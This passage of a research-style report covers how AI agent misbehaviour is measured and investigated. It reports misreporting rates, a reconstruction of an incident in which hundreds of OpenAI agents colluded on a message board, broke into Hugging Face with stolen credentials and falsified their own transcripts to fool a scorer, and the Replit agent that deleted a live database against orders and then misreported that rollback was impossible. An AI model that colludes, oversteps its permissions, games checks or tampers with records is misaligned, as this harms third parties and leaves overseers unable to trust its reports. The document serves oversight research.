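| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% | Rising |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% | Falling |
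| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% | Falling |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | Falling |
| Botched a command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | No clear change |

One agent reported that all ten parts of a task were in place, and the developer's next message contained a database error. Another agent changed a slide's shape when its developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape", although the developer wanted every slide in landscape.

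In about 90% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort or lost trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, the developer said the agent's changes to a login system had destroyed user data. When command-line agents did cause damage, it more often reached beyond the code, for example to a live website. The conversation showed a resolution in only 9% of episodes, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. The low rate of lasting damage therefore depends partly on people watching the agents.

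Episodes became rarer per user message between February 2025 and April 2026. The last column of the table is about shares of episodes, so a rising share doesn't mean that agents broke more rules per message. Command-line sessions made up more of the data in the later months, but rule-breaking gained share within both command-line and editor sessions. The rise in misreporting's share was not statistically significant within either kind of session, so some of the overall rise may reflect the shift to the command line, where misreporting makes up a larger share of episodes. That shift may also explain part of the fall in the overall rate, because command-line sessions had 0.051 episodes per user message, compared with 0.132 in editor sessions.

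### What user pushback misses

Pushback shows where an agent's work differed from what a person wanted, including preferences the person never wrote down. Pushback would not have revealed the refund, because the customer got the money and had no reason to complain.

Developers also correct agents without comment, for example by deleting code, which leaves no episode for Tang and colleagues to find. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) captures some of these corrections by linking sessions to the code that developers finally saved. The dataset now holds almost 18,000 sessions. Only 59% of the code that agents produced survived into the saved version, and developers deleted about 30% of it. A deletion may not be a correction, though, since the developer may have changed plans.

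Estimates of how often users push back depend on how researchers count pushback. Baumann and colleagues find that users push back in 46% of turns and interrupt the agent in another 4.5%. In an earlier release, pushback was 41%. Tang and colleagues, who took most of their command-line sessions from that earlier release, found about one breakdown per 20 user messages. They count a breakdown once even if it spans several messages, and discard any without firm evidence. Baumann and colleagues classify individual messages, so their figure includes a lot of ordinary steering. An LLM judge gave 87.5% of their sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success.

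For *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), Meta's engineers read hundreds of runs that the company's developers had marked "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories. They then built LLM classifiers to find the same problems in about 43,000 runs sampled from five weeks of ordinary use, including runs nobody had complained about. The classifiers found misbehaviour in 29% of runs, most often a failure to follow instructions (16%) or repeated failed tool calls (14%). The engineers required at least 80% of a classifier's detections to be right, so up to a fifth of the flagged cases could be mistakes, and the classifiers also miss some real problems. The method would catch the fault behind a developer's silent deletion only if that fault fitted a category, and it still couldn't catch the refund.

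### How much people let agents do

Usage studies measure how people supervise agents, whether or not anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) combines a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface with sessions from its own product, Claude Code. The tool calls cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link one customer's requests into a complete run. Claude Code provides whole sessions, though nearly all of them concern software.

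The typical Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it. Anthropic suggests that users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks.

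New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every action to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

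On the public interface, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model classified the calls, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so 73% is an upper limit. The model also could not determine whether an action was real, and many of the riskiest calls, such as apparent thefts of data, were probably security tests.

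Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A prompt led to around ten actions. The typical number was five when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. A model inferred both who made the decisions and the user's expertise from transcripts. Anthropic compared the model's labels with automatic records where possible. For example, those records showed changes to code in over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code.

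These averages are useful context for an investigator. If users leave 80% of decisions about method to the agent, an investigator will learn little from a log of the user's requests about how the agent did the task.

### Who is in the data, and which model

Each of these datasets leaves out a large part of agent use. The public logs come from developers who chose to publish their work, the monitoring at OpenAI and Meta covers their own staff, and Anthropic's study of expertise excludes sessions with no person present. An unattended refund agent isn't much like any of these cases, so a shop can't use the 29% at Meta as an estimate for its own agent.

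Selection is strongest when people share only the runs that alarm them. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched 183,420 transcripts posted on X, mostly as screenshots or links, and identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest is less likely to explain the whole rise. However, this comparison doesn't adjust for the number of agent runs, and Claude Code's user base alone doubled between January and mid-February. The collection can show that a behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but it can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

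The counts also depend on how scheming is defined. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also count behaviour that is only misaligned or only covert. Their count could well include an agent that encoded a command to get past a monitor, yet OpenAI reported such behaviour alongside its statement that it had found no scheming. The difference between 698 and zero is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's agents behave better than those on X.

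Failure rates also go out of date as models change. At Meta, agents failed to follow instructions in 18.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, but endless loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6%. If a company switched between these models, rates averaged over both periods would not be accurate for either one.

The tasks people give agents also change over time. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, as people used the agent more to run software, analyse data and write documents. If agents misbehave less on those tasks, the overall rate of misbehaviour will fall even if no model improves. To separate the effect of changing tasks from that of changing models, researchers can compare the same kind of task over time, or run old and new models on the same tasks.

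### From frequencies to causes

Tang and colleagues assigned causes as well as categories, but in 27% of episodes the log didn't support any cause. For faulty code and misreported work, the figure was close to half. The most common cause they did assign, in 36% of episodes, was a failure to follow a clear instruction. This mostly restates the problem, because the developer still doesn't know whether the agent forgot the instruction, misunderstood it or gave something else priority. Tang and colleagues suggest recording more of the project's state, which would help when the missing cause is in the project.

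Large deployments allow experiments that a single trace cannot. For 15 days, Nanda and colleagues randomly split Meta's live traffic in half and, in one half, used a system that monitors agents for misbehaviour and sends them advice. Tool-call failures and interventions by engineers both fell. Because the split was random, the difference is good evidence that the system helped on average. Their other main result, that agents recovered in about 90% of runs with a single intervention by the system, is weaker evidence by itself, because some would have recovered without advice.

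The shop could learn something similar from its own records. Suppose it corrects the policy to 30 days and later reviews 400 refund requests for orders between 31 and 60 days old. It finds that the agent paid 34 of the 40 customers with an approval note (85%) and 18 of the 360 without one (5%). The shop would have strong reason to suspect that the notes lead the agent to pay. But staff may write notes mainly for customers with faulty goods, and the agent might pay those customers because of the faults. Hiding the notes from the agent in a random half of such cases would remove this doubt.

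Even then, the result would apply to requests under the new policy, not to the original refund, which happened when the agent had both the old policy and the note.

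## Incident investigations: reconstructing motives from transcripts

After a serious incident, investigators have to explain the original event from whatever records survive. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what the agents did and try to establish why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

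### The attack

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each task names a program and a vulnerability in it, and the agent must use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The instructions forbid any other method. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the intended method doesn't work, which left many agents with a task they couldn't complete within the rules.

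Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. But they all installed software through the same internal server, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages there for others. Within hours of the first message, agents using this message board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, posting over 70,000 messages and files.

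On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. Agents broke into the company's servers the next day, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, and the investigators never learned why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. About 95% of the attackers ran on HPIM, an unreleased OpenAI research model whose name stands for "highly-persistent internal model", and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitoring had gaps during internal tests, and according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models were responsible.

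### Finding out what was missing

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. OpenAI soon gave them about 200 more transcripts and the whole board, which had 1.2 million entries because agents had split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could have missed a lot without anyone noticing. To check for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts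 contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for the board's location. The investigators then had about 1,300 distinct transcripts, including those from earlier visits, all with the agents' raw reasoning. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable source of six more.

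Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. This claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since one unmatched message in 100 is compatible with a true gap of about 5%. They believe they have transcripts of only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts stop early or have parts missing.

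The fuller set changed the investigators' interpretation. Their draft after the first visit had warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete their data were and had had little time with the larger sets. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They had taken the word "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage of some large project, but it was part of the name of an agent that had been coordinating hundreds of others. They also learned only on the third visit that agents had tampered with their own transcripts.

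### Who wrote what, and when

Once the investigators knew which agents had written and read a message, they could trace how one agent influenced another. In one case, an agent found that it could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It doubted whether this was appropriate, so it asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent reasoned that the email would be social engineering and posted a veto. The first agent read the veto and dropped the idea. Each agent's transcript contained only half of this exchange. Together, the two transcripts and the board are good evidence that the veto changed what the first agent did, although that agent had its own doubts and might have held back anyway.

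The same method shows how far one agent's influence spread. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator's assignments.

This kind of tracing depends on knowing the order of events, and the transcripts had no times for individual actions. They had only an approximate start and end for each run. The investigators therefore looked for places where an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. If entries $a$ and $b$ of a transcript have the known times $t_a$ and $t_b$, the estimate for an entry $k$ between them is

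$$\hat{t}_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Suppose an agent saw the time as 10:00 at entry 200 and as 10:30 at entry 260. The method places entry 220 at 10:10 because it assumes that every entry took equally long. But if one slow command just after entry 200 took 25 of the 30 minutes, entry 220 came at about 10:27.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and tried to predict them. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and a hidden time is easy to predict from its neighbours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates that fell between known times were accurate to within a few minutes.

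An error of a few minutes can change who seems to have thought of something first, though it hardly matters when hundreds of agents join an attack over a morning. One event seemed to have happened before the message board existed, and the investigators think it was misplaced in the transcript, misdated or misclassified.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as an investigator

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 130,000 hours to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of computing (roughly $300 per transcript), which OpenAI provided for free.

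They ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents without gaining from it. In each search, the model read every stretch of every transcript, picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote a report. These reports came to well over a thousand pages.

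The agents made serious mistakes, which the investigators took some time to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception also missed the tampering with transcripts. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand, but they had to accept much of the agents' work unchecked, and they give no overall error rate. They could have estimated one by planting known events in a few transcripts, as developers do to test their monitors, although they had little time for that in six days.

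The analysis agents were also too sympathetic to the agents they read about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the code look harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first summary may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the submission. An investigator who read only these two opinions would have got the wrong impression.

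Wijk and colleagues found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and reading about agents that cooperated against instructions might have led the analysis agents to do the same. A model from another developer would have been more independent, though it could still have made many of the same mistakes. The investigators think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but the work would have taken 130,000 hours, so they had little choice but to use a model.

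### Answers or information about the scorer?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a harmless reason. Researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found such reasons. The post calls this kind of investigation "model forensics".

At Hugging Face, agents taking a hacking test used stolen credentials to reach private datasets, some of which might have contained records of other agents attempting similar tests. Someone who saw only these actions would probably have suspected that the agents were trying to steal answers. Before the investigation, The Decoder reported that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions, in line with what OpenAI had reported.

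The agents' reasoning led the investigators to a different main motive. They took the 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining, on the morning of 11 July, and had analysis agents tag the reasons each had expressed:

| Reason expressed for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
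| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack in its own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent has almost four tags, and at least 86 agents must have both of the two most common tags, so the tags don't separate the theories well. When an analysis agent had to choose one primary motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the classifications in detail.

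The agents' knowledge before the attack is better evidence of their motive. Two days earlier, they could already generate the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by an unintended route. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag this way, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. An agent that merely wanted the answer would have had no reason to avoid seeing it. Some agents gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked.

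The agents that already knew the flag were more likely looking mainly for information about the scorer than for solutions, since many were confident that their own task couldn't be solved by exploiting the program in the intended way. They may still have had some interest in solutions, because a record of another agent exploiting the program that way would also have satisfied the scorer they imagined. Other agents had no clear plan. For example, the agent that first managed to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that logs from earlier runs might contain something new, and that it had plenty of budget left to help the others.

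OpenAI had never set up the scorer that the agents expected to check their transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. Like the refund agent with its outdated policy, they acted on a document that didn't match the system they were in. The shop can discover the refund agent's error by comparing the old policy with the new one, but nothing in the other agents' actions pointed to an imaginary scorer, and the investigators learned of it from the agents' reasoning and messages.

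The motive also affects the remedy. If the agents had wanted answers, OpenAI could have removed their reason to break in by keeping answers off any server they might reach. But an agent looking for information about the scorer would still have had a reason. Removing the impossible tasks would have helped more, because those tasks led most of the agents to look for ways to cheat.

### Did the agents know they were doing wrong?

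The investigators had a model check between 10 and 30 transcripts to see whether the agents thought the attack was part of the test, which would be the most plausible harmless explanation. No agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One noted that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

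The sample was small and came from the earlier transcripts that OpenAI had picked for signs of intrusion. Still, an agent has little reason to write that an action is outside its scope if it believes the action is allowed. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another held back from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about any of this, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way. Others reported problems to the message board, as if it had the authority to deal with them.

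The reasoning is still the agents' own account, and a chain of thought can leave out what influenced it. The investigators would normally check this account against the agents' final actions. Their final submissions would have been especially revealing, but most of the important coordinators stopped running before submitting anything, and the ends of some other transcripts are missing. Wijk and colleagues did not carefully examine what the remaining agents submitted.

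Replays could have provided a more direct test. Investigators could have restored an agent to the moment before it joined, told it that no scorer would read its transcript, and counted how often it still joined. But they could not run HPIM, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but it accounted for only about one attacker in 20 and might have behaved differently from HPIM.

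### Causes that lie in training

The transcripts show that agents often treated messages from strangers on the board as assignments, but not why the models were disposed to do so. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain the behaviour. The agents might also have cooperated because they recognised others with the same problem, or because most of them were copies of one model and found the same plans convincing. Any of these three causes could produce the same messages and reasoning.

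Agents discussed altering the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been unconcerned about who reads their chain of thought because OpenAI tries not to train on it. They also suggest that the agents may have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper. The agents' reasoning doesn't show whether either explanation is right, since a model can acquire a habit without being able to report where it came from.

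ExploitGym can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, before the July test. If agents with access to a board had earned higher rewards, training could have reinforced this behaviour, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed from the published report some details of how HPIM was trained and used.

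### Records within the agents' reach

Records are more useful to an investigation when its subjects can't rewrite them, but the July agents had some access to both records the investigation relied on. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that the agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

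At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in changing their transcripts, or around 50% by looser criteria. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents always aimed to fool the imaginary scorer rather than people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a false entry still misleads people who read it.

Accidental resets caused further gaps. A reset could return an agent's computer to an earlier state, erasing the latest part of the transcript and the agent's own memory of it, but messages on the board survived. Two of the 100 messages in the final sample came from an agent that had lost part of its transcript this way, and its later reasoning shows it finding messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

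Agents could also have altered the board, because they had gained administrator rights on the machines that hosted it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages. They think it unlikely that the board had changed much, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. Agents had also communicated in other places, including outside OpenAI, though probably much less.

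The investigators have a reasonable argument that they did not miss large-scale tampering. Agents would probably have gone through intermediate stages between small tests and complete concealment, and the investigators would expect to have seen some of those stages. However, the investigators did not thoroughly search the board for messages announcing a larger success. The argument also assumes that the agents developed their methods during the period under investigation, and it would be much weaker if they already knew how to hide their work when they arrived.

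### The access terms and OpenAI's own account

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the benchmark. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

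OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version had over 100, so the investigators paraphrased others. Critics objected that a report produced on these terms can't be called independent. They argued that the team was too small, that it should have been able to study the break-ins at OpenAI itself, and that its future access depended on the company's goodwill.

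Wijk and colleagues accept part of this. They write that they knew they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redactions. But they stand by their conclusions. They point out that METR took no payment beyond the free computing, that OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data, and that they could say publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They open by stating that it had not, except where the report notes otherwise.

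The history of the transcripts supports them on one point. When the investigators showed that their first set was badly incomplete, OpenAI provided a much better one. A company intent on controlling the story could have refused. The limits on scope are a stronger objection. Readers can see where the report notes a redaction, but they can't tell what the investigators would have found if they had been free to follow the agents past 13 July or back into training.

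OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covered a longer period than the investigators had examined, including agents' use of message boards in training and the break-ins to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this additional material. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, but OpenAI had drawn partly on their findings, so agreement between the two about the agents' motives is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. OpenAI also says that it used what it had learned to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. That should help against a repeat, but may not help with a different kind of incident.

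### A deleted database at Replit

Most incidents are much smaller. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, the agent ran a command that wiped the application's live database after he had told it to make no further changes without permission. Lemkin posted screenshots of the session, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion.

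In this case, the log was enough to establish what had happened, because it contained the instruction, the command and the result in one conversation with one agent. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent admitted that it had broken the instruction and said it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

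The agent's statements deserve different amounts of trust. Its admission matched the log. Its claim about the rollback concerned Replit's system, so Lemkin could disprove it by trying a rollback. Its claim to have panicked can't be tested that way, because the log could show whether the queries had come back empty but not whether that had led the agent to act. The agent also wrote its explanation after the deletion, in reply to a person who was plainly upset, whereas the reasoning in the Hugging Face transcripts came before the actions it explains.

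Replit could prevent a repeat without knowing the agent's motive. The agent had been able to change live data while it was supposed to be developing software, and Masad said the company would separate the development and live databases. This fixes the system, as replacing the refund agent's old policy does, but it doesn't show whether the agent would break a different instruction in the future.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

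On 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. As The Decoder describes it, AI companies would systematically record cases in which agents act against people's intentions, and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in a report that May.

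Investigators would first establish the extent and character of the behaviour, including which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the root cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether it had appeared suddenly. They would also ask whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with that cause.

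The August investigation had only part of the access that this would take:

| What METR's proposal asks for | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for analysis; no access to HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts with a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board |
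| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without selected data, for the most thorough cases | Outside the agreed scope |

Researchers could also apply the logic of a replay to the model's training. They would train one version with the suspected data and another without it, then compare how often each joins an unauthorised message board. A large difference would be good evidence that the data helped to cause the behaviour. Repeating all of a frontier model's training would be extremely expensive. Researchers could instead repeat only the last stage or use a smaller model, but they would then have to show that the result holds for the original. Searching the training data is cheaper but provides weaker evidence, because examples of a behaviour can be common in the data without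 having caused the model to behave that way.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months but suggests that narrower ones could give the public the basic facts sooner. The August report, which fits that description, took four weeks from agreement to publication.

Some of the records an investigation needs must be made before anything goes wrong. OpenAI could have spared the investigators a lot of guesswork by recording the exact time of every action and keeping transcripts that survive a reset. Copies of the message board from before the agents gained administrator rights would have shown whether anyone had altered it later. These records also have to be kept out of the agents' reach. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of what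 they do.

The model itself is also evidence. OpenAI had good reason to lock HPIM away, since agents running on it had just broken into another company. But if OpenAI kept a copy that investigators could run in a properly isolated environment, they could test whether HPIM agents still join the attack when they know no scorer will read their transcripts.
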